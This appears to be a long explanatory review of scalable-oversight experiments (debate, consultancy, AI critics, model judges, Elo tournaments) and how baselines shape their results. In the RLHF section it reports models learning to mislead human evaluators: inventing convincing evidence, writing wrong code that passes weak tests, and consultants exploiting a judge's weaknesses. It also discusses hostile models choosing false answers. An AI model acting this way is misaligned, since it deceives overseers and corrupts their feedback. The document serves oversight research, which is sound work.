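
- Overall accuracy did not improve significantly.
- The Brier score was worse, at 0.376 compared with 0.329 for the other half.
- Accuracy on the questions that the chatbot had got wrong was significantly higher.

Recchia and colleagues attribute the Brier result to deference. Participants who had not read the arguments moved further toward the chatbot's answer and became more confident in it, and the chatbot was right three times out of four. Overall accuracy alone would have hidden the benefit of the arguments, and the Brier score alone would have made them look harmful. The benefit was found in an exploratory analysis, so it needs confirmation, but it concerns the cases oversight is meant to catch, those in which the chatbot is wrong.

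The second experiment, in which freelancers researched GPT-4's answers online, shows that judges can improve on average while trusting mistakes more. After the research, participants were more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones, yet the odds they gave to the correct answer had roughly doubled on average since they first read GPT-4's answer. Both can be true because GPT-4 was right 75% of the time, so any general increase in trust moves most of the probabilities in the right direction. The same research on mostly false answers could have made participants worse judges.

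### When training raises approval

If people tend to accept convincing mistakes, training a model on their approval may produce more of them. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this with two small open models of about 7 billion parameters. One answered QuALITY questions and argued for its choice, and the other wrote programs for APPS, a benchmark of coding problems with hidden tests.

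The researchers trained the reading model with two reward models, one that imitated people's judgments of arguments about QuALITY stories and one based on general preferences between chatbot answers. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, a stand-in for the few easy tests that people tend to write when they check code. They did not ask the models to deceive anyone. Thirty-five freelancers judged the reading answers, with the story available and three minutes per question, and 10 students judged the programs, with ten minutes each. The judges did not know whether an output came from before or after the training.

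| Task and reward | Change in human approval (points) | Human error rate | False acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of arguments | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models became harder to supervise, even though correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. When models had been trained on judgments of arguments, people were wrong about the models' answers to the reading questions more than half the time. A developer who tracked only correctness would have seen almost no effect, and one who tracked only approval would have concluded that the models had improved.

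The human error rate also doesn't capture all of the damage. With the general preference reward, it rose by 7 points, while the false acceptance rate rose by almost 24. People probably also became more willing to accept right answers, which would have offset some of the new mistakes. Wen and colleagues calculated the false acceptance rate only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the before and after rates cover the same questions.

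Lower effort doesn't seem to explain the result. The freelancers used the full three minutes in both conditions, and the students spent slightly longer on the programs written after training. The error rate rose for 71% to 90% of evaluators, depending on the setup. Some wrong programs passed every test the students wrote, and the reading model invented more convincing evidence. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the models improved at the task and misled people far less when they were wrong, which suggests that the flawed reward was the cause.

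Wen and colleagues also found that people accepted more of the wrong reading answers with full confidence, but they warn against treating these ratings as probabilities. In the programming task, the payments gave people a reason to overstate their confidence. A correct verdict with full confidence earned $9 and a wrong one $1. At 75% confidence the payments were $4 and $2, and an unsure answer earned $2. Someone who thought the odds were even could therefore expect $5 on average by claiming certainty, but only $2 by saying they were unsure. A proper scoring rule rewards people for reporting their true confidence, so a Brier score calculated from these ratings would mean little.

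This experiment used small models and short time limits, so the size of the effect may not carry over to current models. However, the judge hacking described earlier works in the same way.

### Catching bugs and inventing them

One response to false acceptances is to give the judge a critic, a model that points out possible errors. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained to review code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT and recorded each bug, so the researchers could check whether a review mentioned it. CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught substantially more of these bugs than experienced contractors, who took a median of about 50 minutes per review. On naturally occurring errors, raters preferred CriticGPT's reviews to human ones 63% of the time.

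But the models also invented more bugs and raised more trivial complaints than people did. These errors could lead someone to reject a sound program. The share of bugs caught doesn't measure how often that would happen, because every program in the two test sets contained a known bug.

Suppose 20 of 100 programs have a serious bug. An unaided reviewer catches 10 of the bugs and wrongly rejects 4 of the 80 sound programs. With a critic, the reviewer catches 16 bugs but wrongly rejects 20 sound programs. The critic would raise the detection rate from 50% to 80% on a test set of only faulty programs, but lower the reviewer's accuracy on the full 100 from 86% to 76%. Whether the critic is worth using depends on how bad a missed bug is compared with a false alarm, and accuracy counts the two as equal.

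McAleese and colleagues found that longer reviews caught more real bugs but also contained more spurious ones. They could change this balance by adjusting how strongly their system favored longer reviews, but they did not know which balance would produce the best training data. Teams of a contractor and CriticGPT were about as thorough as the models alone and invented fewer bugs, though still more than contractors working alone.

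The same tension affects any review that uses a series of checks. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* presents a theoretical model of such reviews, in which the reviewer rejects a claim as soon as it fails one check. Each additional check makes the reviewer more likely to reject a false claim, but also more likely to reject a true one, since people make mistakes when checking. For example, suppose a false claim has a 50% chance of passing each check, a true claim has a 97% chance, and the checks are independent. After one check, the reviewer accepts half of the false claims and rejects 3% of the true ones. After five, the reviewer accepts only about 3% of the false claims but rejects about 14% of the true ones.

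Critics can still be useful for finding cases that deserve a second look. McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training examples that a contractor had rated as flawless, and had people review those in which it reported a problem. The reviewers found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially in 24% of these, compared with 6% when a second contractor rated supposedly flawless answers without a critic. However, the reviewers had read the critic's complaint, which may have influenced them.

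McAleese and colleagues also tested judge accuracy directly, using pairs of solutions to hard programming problems, only one of which worked. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick the working solution and could not run the code. An early version of the critic did not significantly improve their choices. The researchers had to sample many solutions to find problems difficult enough to challenge people, so they suspect that the bugs were too hard for the critic.

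Pointing a judge toward the error may not be enough either. In Recchia and colleagues' second experiment, GPT-4's list of points to check did not raise accuracy, even though experts had confirmed that the list for each wrong answer included at least one item likely to lead a non-expert in the right direction.

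## Model judges: how the baseline decides the result

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so many researchers use a weaker language model to judge a stronger one. Carro and colleagues ran both kinds of experiment and collected 507 decisions from people and more than 75,000 from models. Researchers can also test a model judge on the same question under every protocol, because it keeps no memory of earlier sessions, whereas a person who has read one debate can't come back to the question fresh. They can also swap in a weaker or stronger judge to see how the gap in ability between judge and debater affects the result. But a model may respond to arguments differently from a person.

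### Nine tasks and four judges

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues used model judges to test whether debate works beyond the QuALITY stories. They made two-option questions from nine datasets and sampled 128 from each. The study took about 5 million model calls.

- In three reading tasks, only the debaters and consultants saw the text. These were QuALITY, BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles) and a version of GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, in which the hidden text was an expert's explanation of the answer.
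- In five closed tasks, the judge saw everything the debaters saw. These were the ordinary GPQA, MMLU, TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions), PrOntoQA (artificial logic puzzles) and GSM8KQA (school mathematics problems with solutions written as code).
- The ninth task, MMMU, had college-level questions with images, which the judge could also see.

Gemini Pro 1.5 played the debaters and the consultants. The judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0 and Gemini Pro 1.5, and only Gemini Pro 1.5 could judge the image task. Debates and consultancies ran for three rounds, with up to 150 words per turn. The consultant argued for the right answer in one session and the wrong answer in another. Each judge also answered the questions directly and, on the reading tasks, again with the full text.

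Debate beat assigned consultancy on all nine tasks, although the paper is inconsistent about whether the difference on the image task was statistically significant. The comparison with direct answering depended on the task and the judge:

| Judge | Debate vs direct answering, reading tasks | Debate vs direct answering, closed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Slightly better |
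| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No significant difference |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Better | Worse |

There was no significant difference on the image task. On the reading tasks, every judge did best when it was just given the text. The same debates therefore look consistently successful compared with assigned consultancy, mixed compared with direct answering, and unsuccessful compared with giving the judge the text.

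Kenton and colleagues consider GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 the most informative judges on the closed tasks. They think Gemma 7B was probably too weak to learn much from a debate and that Gemini Pro 1.5 was no weaker than the debaters. Their reading of the table is reasonable, but only one of the two remaining judges clearly benefited from debate, and the benefit was small.

One possible explanation is that developers mostly train and test models on answering questions, and rarely on judging arguments. Kenton and colleagues read 24 debates, from two closed tasks, in which their strongest judge had chosen the wrong answer. In 11 of the 12 logic debates, the judge had made a logical error, often after the losing debater had correctly identified the flaw in its opponent's argument. A model trained to judge debates might choose the right answer more often from the same transcripts.

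Changes to the debates made little difference to the judge's accuracy. It was about the same with one round as with three, and it didn't fall substantially when debaters submitted their first attempt at each turn instead of the most persuasive of four. Asking the judge to reason step by step before answering either had no significant effect or lowered its accuracy.

### What each baseline tests

Each comparison answers a different question about debate:

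| Baseline | What it would mean for debate to win |
|---|---|
| Judge answering directly | The debate adds something to what the judge knows |
| Judge with the hidden text | The arguments are more useful than the source |
| Assigned consultancy | An opponent helps when a lone adviser is wrong half the time |
| Open consultancy | An opponent helps when a lone adviser picks its own answer |
| Stronger model's own answer | Debate with a weak judge is more accurate than having no judge |

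Assigned consultancy is a weak baseline because a trusting judge does badly under it. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael says that the model judge in Khan and colleagues' study believed the consultant about 90% of the time. A judge who did this whether or not the consultant was right would score only 50%. Such trust does less harm in a debate, because the judge cannot believe both sides. Debate can therefore beat consultancy by a wide margin even if the judge learns very little from it.

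Kenton and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. They write that the evidence for debate would be strong if it clearly beat direct answering, or even matched the accuracy of a judge with the text, but that it did neither.

Assigned consultancy can be defended on the grounds that it models the worst case of RLHF, as Michael and colleagues intended, and that researchers who want a safe method should test it under those conditions. The baseline also exposes a real danger, which is that a consultant can obscure relevant evidence. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* points out that this caused many of the judges' errors in Michael and colleagues' human consultancies. In a debate, an opponent has a reason to bring that evidence up.

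Roger (2024), in *Open consultancy*, argued that researchers should use the open version as the baseline instead. He considers a model that may have hidden aims but that developers have trained to be as convincing as possible. Let *t* be how convincing the best case for the true answer is, and *f* how convincing the best case for the false answer is. If the model can choose its side and knows both values, it will argue for the truth whenever *t* > *f*, because that earns more reward. Assigned consultancy beats chance under the same condition, so Roger concludes that letting the model choose is about as safe. When *t* = *f*, a hostile model can pick the false answer every time, whereas assigned consultancy would still be right half the time. Roger replies that anyone who knew the two were equal should toss a coin instead of consulting an AI. In practice, an overseer may not know which questions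 are like this.

Khan, lead author on the debate study mentioned above, disputes the assumption that true arguments are more convincing to a non-expert who hears only one side. He says he could write a plausible argument that the square root of 3 is rational and another that it is irrational. A judge might accept either one alone, but would have to choose after seeing both. On this view, how convincing an argument is depends on the protocol. Khan also argues that where falsehoods are easier to defend, assigned consultancy is the safer form, since a hostile model can't take every opportunity to mislead.

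Both sides say that their baseline resembles RLHF. Roger points out that in ordinary RLHF the model chooses what to say, as it does in open consultancy. In a reply to his essay, a researcher who had used the assigned version agreed that open consultancy was a good baseline but wanted to compare it with an open form of debate. The researcher added that judges may stop paying attention once a model is usually right, so developers might concentrate supervision on cases where it is likely to be wrong. Among those cases, the share of right answers could fall back toward 50%.

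The disagreement is partly empirical. Roger proposed training a consultant to be convincing, letting it choose its side, and checking whether it learned to defend answers it believed were false. He gave a 70% probability that open consultancy trained this way would beat debate on QuALITY. Recchia and colleagues also suggest comparing oversight protocols with open consultancy.

### When the stronger model chooses its answer

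Kenton and colleagues tested open consultancy without training a new consultant. They took their existing sessions and kept those in which the assigned answer matched the one Gemini Pro 1.5 gave when asked directly. For open debate, they labelled the debater defending Gemini's answer the protagonist. This leaves the transcripts unchanged, so the judge's overall accuracy is essentially the same in open debate as in assigned debate. The judge's accuracy changes much more in consultancy, because the filter removes most of the sessions in which the consultant defended the wrong answer. Gemini Pro 1.5 chose the right answer on 88% of the reading questions, 84% of the closed questions and 71% of the image questions.

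With this baseline, debate no longer had a consistent advantage. On the reading tasks, judges were more accurate with open consultancy than with debate. On the closed and image tasks, the strongest judge did about equally well with either protocol, while weaker judges did better with open consultancy.

Judges made different kinds of mistakes in open consultancy and open debate, which the overall figures don't show. They were somewhat more accurate in open consultancy when the stronger model had chosen the right answer, but much more accurate in open debate when it had chosen the wrong one. In consultancy, judges found the consultant about equally convincing when it was right and when it was wrong.

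An invented example shows how these two differences combine. Suppose a judge has the following accuracy:

| | Open consultancy | Open debate |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger model is right | 95% | 88% |
| Stronger model is wrong | 20% | 50% |

If the stronger model is right on a share *p* of the questions, overall accuracy is

consultancy: 0.95*p* + 0.20(1 − *p*)

debate: 0.88*p* + 0.50(1 − *p*)

Debate loses 7 points on questions that the model gets right and gains 30 on questions that it gets wrong. If *p* is the share of questions that the model gets right, the protocols are equal when 0.07*p* = 0.30(1 − *p*), which gives *p* = 0.30 ÷ 0.37, or about 81%.

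| Stronger model is right on | Open consultancy | Open debate | Accepting the model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88% of questions | 86.0% | 83.4% | 88% |
| 84% of questions | 83.0% | 81.9% | 84% |
| 71% of questions | 73.3% | 77.0% | 71% |
| 50% of questions | 57.5% | 69.0% | 50% |

The judge behaves the same way in every row, but which protocol does better changes within the range of 71% to 88% that Kenton and colleagues observed. Their results did not reverse as clearly, since the strongest judge did about equally well with both protocols on the image task. One reason is that real judges' error rates also vary between tasks.

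In the example, whenever open consultancy beats debate, accepting the model's answer without a judge beats both. As models improve, *p* rises, and catching mistakes adds less to a protocol's overall accuracy. If the judge's verdict is the reward in training, the second row of the first table matters more. Wrong answers earn a reward 80% of the time under this consultancy and 50% of the time under this debate.

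Roger made a related point when discussing Kenton and colleagues' paper. He sees open consultancy as a way to find out what a model believes, so he wasn't surprised that it failed to catch the model's sincere mistakes. In his version, developers accept the answer that a trained consultant chooses. Kenton and colleagues replied that they report the judge's verdict because they want to know what feedback the consultant would receive in training.

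Accuracy on the model's mistakes may also reflect how hard the questions are. Judges were less accurate with a wrong consultant in the open version than in the assigned one. Kenton and colleagues suspect this is because the questions a strong model gets wrong are harder than average, while random assignment produces wrong consultants on easy and hard questions alike.

### A critic that is free to agree

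In May 2026, Elasky and colleagues removed the assigned sides from debate as well. One model, the proposer, writes a solution and defends it. A critic decides whether it agrees with the solution and argues for its view, and a weaker judge then accepts or rejects the solution. The baseline, open consultancy, is the same process without the critic. The judge can see the whole problem, so the critic has no hidden text to reveal. The tasks were 976 competitive programming problems and the 120 puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, which require working out the rule that transforms one colored grid into another.

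The study scored the judges by macro-F1 because a judge can get high accuracy by always giving the same verdict. The F1 score for each verdict is the harmonic mean of two proportions, so it is low if either one is low. For rejection, these are the share of rejected solutions that were wrong and the share of wrong solutions that the judge rejected. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for acceptance and rejection. The strongest programming model in the study solved 73.7% of the problems. A judge that accepted all of that model's solutions would be 73.7% accurate but have a macro-F1 of only 0.42, because its F1 for rejection would be zero. A judge that tossed a coin would have a macro-F1 of about 0.47.

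| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 from adding the critic (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Grid puzzles | +14.0 |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Grid puzzles | +15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 |

The first three gains are significant and the last two changes are not. In the successful pairings, the critic reduced the false acceptance rate by 7 to 10 points without making judges reject many more correct solutions. These gains are better evidence for debate than a win over assigned consultancy, because the consultant in the baseline defended an answer it had produced itself.

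Elasky and colleagues argue that two conditions explain the split. The critic has to be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge has to check what the critic says. In both unsuccessful pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, or barely better, and the judge did less checking once it had a critic. Among the correct verdicts the researchers reviewed, gpt-oss-20B had done its own checking in 67% to 82% of cases under consultancy and 16% to 31% under debate. With only five pairings, the explanation remains a hypothesis, as the researchers say.

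The size of the gain also depended on the judge's prompt. With a simpler prompt, the first pairing's lead fell from 14.0 points to 7.3, because the judge did better under consultancy while its debate score barely changed. About half of the original lead had come from a prompt that weakened the baseline. Giving the baseline more computing power by adding a second independent consultant did not close the gap on the programming tasks.

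The critic's first message accounted for nearly all the benefit. Judges did just as well without the later rebuttals, so a single critique would be enough when the aim is only to label an answer.

### Two advisers who can change their minds

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested another alternative to debate in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*. They asked two strong models the same questions and kept the 620 on which exactly one model was right. In their protocol, the two models look for the source of their disagreement, and each may adopt the other's answer. They stop when they agree or after five turns, and a weaker judge then gives the final answer. In the debates used for comparison, neither model could change its position.

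The questions came from GPQA and two other sets of expert-level multiple-choice questions. Average accuracy over two pairs of advisers and two judges was as follows:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Independent arguments from both models | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |
| Better adviser's initial answer | 64.6% |

Jiang and colleagues emphasize the new protocol's 12.9-point lead over debate. Its lead over independent arguments is about 5 points, and it scores 2.5 points lower than simply accepting the better adviser's initial answer. Debate's own result depends even more clearly on the baseline. Debate raised the judges' accuracy by almost 30 points over their unaided score, but picking between the two advisers at random would have produced 50%, because one of them was always right. Debate would look excellent in a study that reported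 only the unaided baseline.

The judge also had almost no effect on the answers in the new protocol. The advisers agreed on at least 96% of questions, and the judge then adopted their answer at least 99.5% of the time. The 62.1% therefore mostly measures how often two models agree on the right answer after discussion. Jiang and colleagues assume that the advisers generally reason honestly. If both advisers settled on the same false answer, a judge this compliant would almost always accept it.

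### Results that change with the judge

In the same experiment, changing the judge affected debate's score far more than disagreement resolution's. With GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking as advisers on GPQA, debate scored 69.2% when GPT-4o-mini was the judge and 46.8% when Gemma-3-4B was. Disagreement resolution scored 77.2% and 74.3% with the same judges. Its lead over debate would therefore have been 8 points in a study that used only GPT-4o-mini and 27.5 points in one that used only Gemma-3-4B.

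Carro and colleagues found that even the direction of the effect can vary. Six of their model judges gave an answer before and after reading debates between copies of Claude Opus 4.5, with no instructions to hold any particular belief:

| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
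| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the rise for GPT-5.2 and the fall for Gemma-3-4B were significant. Claude Sonnet 4 also judged assigned consultancies, where its accuracy fell from 84.4% to 76.6%. Its accuracy after a debate was about 2 points higher than after a consultancy, but about 6 points lower than before the debate. A paper that reported only the comparison with consultancy could present debate as the better protocol, even though this judge was more accurate without either.

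Carro and colleagues also instructed models to believe something true or false about the topic, to imitate people with prior beliefs. When Claude Sonnet 4 was instructed to hold a false belief, its accuracy fell from 13.1% to 8.1% after a debate. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. A model that sticks to a false belief may only be following its instructions, so this is weak evidence about how people revise beliefs they really hold.

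A judge may also rate the same answer differently depending on what it sees alongside it. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026) had six models rate identical answers with and without statements from six other people, who either all supported the correct answer, all supported the same wrong one, or split evenly. On questions from TruthfulQA, Mistral-7B gave higher ratings when the others were right and lower ratings when they were wrong. Four judges, including GPT-4o and GPT-5.4-mini, did the opposite, and Qwen2.5-7B's ratings hardly changed.

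The researchers wrote the six people's statements themselves and did not test debate transcripts. But debate, consultancy and direct answering each show the judge different material, so part of a change in accuracy between protocols may come from a particular model's habit of following or resisting other people's opinions. Guerra and colleagues recommend reporting results for each judge separately, because an average can hide shifts in opposite directions, and checking judges on answers of known quality. On a five-point scale, their four open models gave correct answers an average of 3.9 and wrong ones 2.3. When the judges could see the official answer, the averages were 4.9 and 1.6.

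Using more copies of the same judge doesn't solve the problem. In Carro and colleagues' experiments with instructed beliefs, a majority vote among seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 was 56.3% accurate after a debate, not significantly more than the 53.8% for three copies. Using different models helped more than adding copies. When seven judges drawn from five models discussed a debate, their accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3%, while that of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 went from 50.9% to 48.1%.

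## Tournaments: win rates of honest and dishonest sides

Tournaments vary the debaters, which most of the experiments described so far kept fixed while changing the protocol or the judge. Researchers set models of different strengths against one another, rate each by how often it persuades the judge, and check whether judges are more accurate when the debaters are more persuasive. That relationship matters because training on a judge's verdicts would make debaters more persuasive.

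### Win rates and Elo ratings

A debater's win rate is how often the judge picks the answer it argued for. Some answers are easier to defend than others, so a debater may win only because it had the easier answer. Khan and colleagues therefore ran every match twice, with the debaters swapping answers, and averaged the two results. A debater that wins 80% of the time with one set of answers and 40% with the other has a win rate of 60%, and counts as more persuasive than its opponent.

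A win rate also depends on the opponent, since 60% against a strong debater means more than 60% against a weak one. The Elo rating, which comes from chess, puts all the debaters on one scale. In the version that Khan and colleagues use, two debaters with ratings E₁ and E₂ should have these results:

win rate of debater 1 = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁) ÷ 400))

Equal ratings predict a win rate of 50%. A 100-point lead predicts 64%, a 200-point lead 76% and a 400-point lead 91%. The predictions depend only on the differences between ratings, so researchers set one debater (here, a basic version of Claude 2.1) to zero and choose the other ratings so that the predictions best fit the observed win rates.

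A debater's rating measures how well it persuades a particular judge, which may not reflect the quality of its arguments. When Khan and colleagues told debaters to write 100, 200 or 300 words, the longer arguments earned higher ratings from GPT-4-Turbo, so they set strict word limits before comparing debaters.

### The advantage of arguing for the truth

If the researchers know the right answers, they can give each debater two ratings, one for arguing the correct answer and one for arguing the incorrect one. The same formula then compares one debater's correct rating with the other's incorrect rating. The difference between a debater's two ratings measures how much arguing the correct answer helps it persuade the judge.

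Suppose the first debater's 80% win rate in the example above came from arguing correct answers and its 40% from arguing incorrect ones. Its correct rating is then about 241 points above the second debater's incorrect rating. The second debater won 60% of the time when it argued correct answers, so its correct rating is about 70 points above the first's incorrect rating. Arguing the correct answer helped in this match, but each debater has to face several opponents before we can tell how much of the advantage belongs to each.

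The swapped win rate and the ordinary rating require no answer key, because they depend only on whom the judge believed. Developers could use them on questions that nobody can answer yet. The separate ratings for the correct and incorrect sides and the judge's accuracy all require a key.

Khan and colleagues recommend using debaters' ordinary rating to improve them, even when an answer key is available. Models trained to be honest sometimes concede when researchers assign them the wrong answer. If a debater always conceded then, the judge would be 100% accurate, but the protocol would be useless on questions where the debater didn't know the answer. This behavior shows up in the rating, because a debater that concedes whenever it is assigned the wrong answer loses half its matches.

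### From win rates to accuracy

In a debate between copies of one model, the judge is right exactly when the honest side wins, so the honest side's win rate equals the judge's accuracy. The Elo formula therefore predicts accuracy from the gap between the model's rating when it argues for correct answers and its rating when it argues for incorrect ones. A 100-point gap predicts 64% accuracy, and the 76% accuracy of Khan and colleagues' model judges corresponds to a gap of about 200 points. If training raised both ratings by 300 points, the model would easily beat its earlier version, but the judge would be no more accurate.

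Consultancy has no opponent, so the relationship is different. Let T be how often the judge accepts a consultant who argues for the true answer, and F how often the judge accepts one who argues for the false answer. Under assigned consultancy, each case makes up half of the sessions. The judge is right with probability T in the first case and 1 − F in the second, which gives

accuracy = T/2 + (1 − F)/2 = 1/2 + (T − F)/2

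consultant's win rate = (T + F)/2

The win rate depends on the sum of T and F, while accuracy depends on their difference. A consultant can therefore become more persuasive on both sides and leave the judge worse off:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| True answer accepted (T) | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| False answer accepted (F) | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Consultant's win rate | 0.75 | 0.875 |
| Accuracy, assigned consultancy | 0.65 | 0.575 |
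| Accuracy, open consultancy, model right on 88% of questions | 0.84 | 0.86 |

The last row applies the same acceptance rates to open consultancy, where accuracy rises instead. At these rates, the extra persuasion raises accuracy whenever the model is right on more than 80% of questions.

The formulas also imply that under assigned consultancy, a judge's maximum accuracy falls as the consultant's win rate *w* rises above one half. T can't exceed 1, so accuracy can be at most 1.5 − *w*. A judge who accepts 90% of what consultants argue can't be more than 60% accurate. Khan and colleagues' model judge, which accepted about that share, was 54% accurate. Debate between copies has no such limit, because every win for one side is a loss for the other.

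### Twenty debaters on one task

Khan and colleagues' tournament, published in 2024, had 20 debaters, but they were all variants of four models: seven of GPT-4-Turbo, seven of Claude 2.1, five of GPT-3.5-Turbo and one of Claude 1.3. Some variants used the most persuasive of up to 32 candidate arguments, some revised their arguments after criticism, and some did both.

Each debater played four opponents of similar rank on 291 QuALITY questions, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. To measure accuracy, the researchers then had each debater argue against a copy of itself on 400 different questions, so luck on particular questions can't affect both the ratings and the accuracies.

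Debaters were more persuasive when they argued for the correct answer. Both this advantage and judge accuracy increased with the debaters' ratings. The pattern held when Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo judged the debates, although both were less accurate than GPT-4-Turbo. By contrast, when consultants chose from more candidates, those arguing for false answers gained more than those arguing for true ones, and judge accuracy fell.

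Khan and colleagues suggest that chat models already argue well for the truth but poorly for falsehoods, so selecting the best of many attempts can improve the false case more. The limit described above adds to this effect, because when consultants already win most of their sessions, T is close to 1 and most further gains have to come from F.

The results for debate may depend on the software that checked quotations. Stronger debaters used more verified quotes, while weaker ones invented quotes more often. In a separate test with the strongest debaters, the judge was most accurate when it saw only quotes, less accurate when it saw both quotes and arguments, and least accurate when it saw only arguments. The rise in accuracy could therefore come partly from debaters choosing better evidence, and it might not appear in subjects where software can't check quotations.

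The ratings were also a poor guide to how accurately people judged. Khan and colleagues collected 519 human judgments of debates and consultancies by two weaker models, Claude 2.1 (rated 79) and GPT-3.5-Turbo (rated −60). The strongest debater, a version of GPT-4-Turbo, was rated 141. People were less accurate with both weaker debaters than with GPT-4-Turbo, as expected from the ratings. But their results with the two weaker debaters were very similar, even though those two were 139 points apart, more than twice the 62-point gap between Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo. The researchers conclude that people and models are persuaded by different things.

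### A weaker trend on nine tasks

Kenton and colleagues ran a similar tournament later in 2024 on their nine datasets. The five debaters were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0, Gemini Pro 1.5, and a version of Gemini Pro 1.5 that picked the most persuasive of four attempts. Each debater made only an opening argument. Gemini Pro 1.5 judged 512 debates, or about 57 per dataset. Their rating formula divides the gap between two debaters by 500 instead of 400, so a 100-point lead means a win rate of 61%, and their rating gaps aren't directly comparable with Khan and colleagues'.

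All five debaters did better when arguing for the correct answer. On the reading tasks, both this advantage and the judge's accuracy rose with the debaters' ratings, though the advantage grew only slightly. On the closed tasks, where nothing was hidden from the judge, the advantage showed no clear trend, and neither the ratings nor the judge's accuracy varied much. Kenton and colleagues think this may be because judges on these tasks depend less on what the debaters write. They describe the overall effect on accuracy as small and doubt that Khan and colleagues' result generalizes well beyond QuALITY.

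One comparison in the study varies persuasiveness while keeping the model the same. Letting Gemini Pro 1.5 pick the best of four attempts raised its rating but made little difference to accuracy. This is consistent with the debater improving about equally on the honest and dishonest sides.

With only five debaters, a judge's bias against one of them may also change the slope noticeably. Both Gemini judges rated GPT-3.5 lower than its general ability would suggest, and the researchers suspect that models favor arguments from their own family.

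### Training a model to win

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 to debate, rather than simulating training by choosing the best of several attempts. They first had it imitate transcripts of debates by people and by GPT-4 models, then had it debate copies of itself about QuALITY stories that the judge couldn't see. At each turn, the model wrote two speeches, and the researchers played out the rest of the debate from each. They then trained the model to prefer the speech that left the judge more confident in the model's side.

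The judge was GPT-4-Turbo, trained on human verdicts from earlier studies. Without that training, it was overconfident and agreed with consultants 72% of the time, even before the consultants had learned to persuade it. The debaters' reward depended only on the judge's confidence and used no answer key.

Arnesen and colleagues tested versions of the debater saved at different points in training on 433 new questions. The initial version won 31% of its debates against the others, and the final version won 67%. This is a difference of about 262 Elo points, which predicts that the final version would beat the initial one 82% of the time, close to the 82.5% they report.

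Judge accuracy rose by 4 percentage points, a small but highly significant gain. Debate averaged 77% accuracy in this study, and at that level a 4-point gain adds about 40 rating points to the honest side's advantage. The model's overall rating rose by more than six times that amount, so most of its new skill helped the honest and dishonest sides alike.

For comparison, the researchers trained the same model as a consultant. Its win rate rose from 36% to about 50%, with no apparent change in accuracy, which averaged 68% during training. If accuracy stayed at that level, the formulas above imply that the judge's acceptance rate rose by the same amount for true answers (T, from 0.54 to 0.68) and false ones (F, from 0.18 to 0.32). Khan and colleagues' consultants reduced accuracy, but their judge already accepted most of the answers consultants argued for. Arnesen and colleagues had trained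 their judge to be more sceptical, which left room for T to rise along with F.

They also tested how much of debate's advantage came from the debaters answering each other:

| Protocol | What the judge sees | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | One side only | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | Each side separately, with the two verdicts averaged | 72% |
| Double consultancy | Both sides together, with no replies | 75% |
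| Debate | Both sides together, with replies | 77% |

Seven of the nine points between single consultancy and debate appear even when the two sides don't respond to each other. The other two points may not come from rebuttals either, because the double consultancies used the model trained as a consultant. In a separate test, one-turn debates, which allowed no rebuttal, were as accurate as two-turn debates. These results are a problem for the original argument for debate, which relies on refutation being easier than lying.

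But training did change the debaters in useful ways. The final debater quoted almost twice as many words from the story as the initial one, whereas training made the consultant quote 70% fewer (an uncertain estimate) and repeat itself more. The correlation between win rates with the trained judge and win rates with an untrained GPT-4o judge was 0.98 for debaters, but only 0.51 for consultants. This suggests that the consultant had learned to exploit one judge's weaknesses, while the debater had learned something that also persuades other models.

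### Separate ratings for overseer and opponent

The tournaments above rate the debaters but not the judge. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) rates both. It gives each model one rating as an overseer and another as an opponent, then uses the standard Elo formula to predict how often a given overseer will defeat a given opponent. In its debate game, the judge is the overseer and the debaters are the opponent, and the overseer wins by picking the correct answer.

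The opponent's rating here measures how often the judge is wrong after a debate between two sides, one of which is honest. If a stronger model argues better for both answers, it can become more persuasive without changing this rating.

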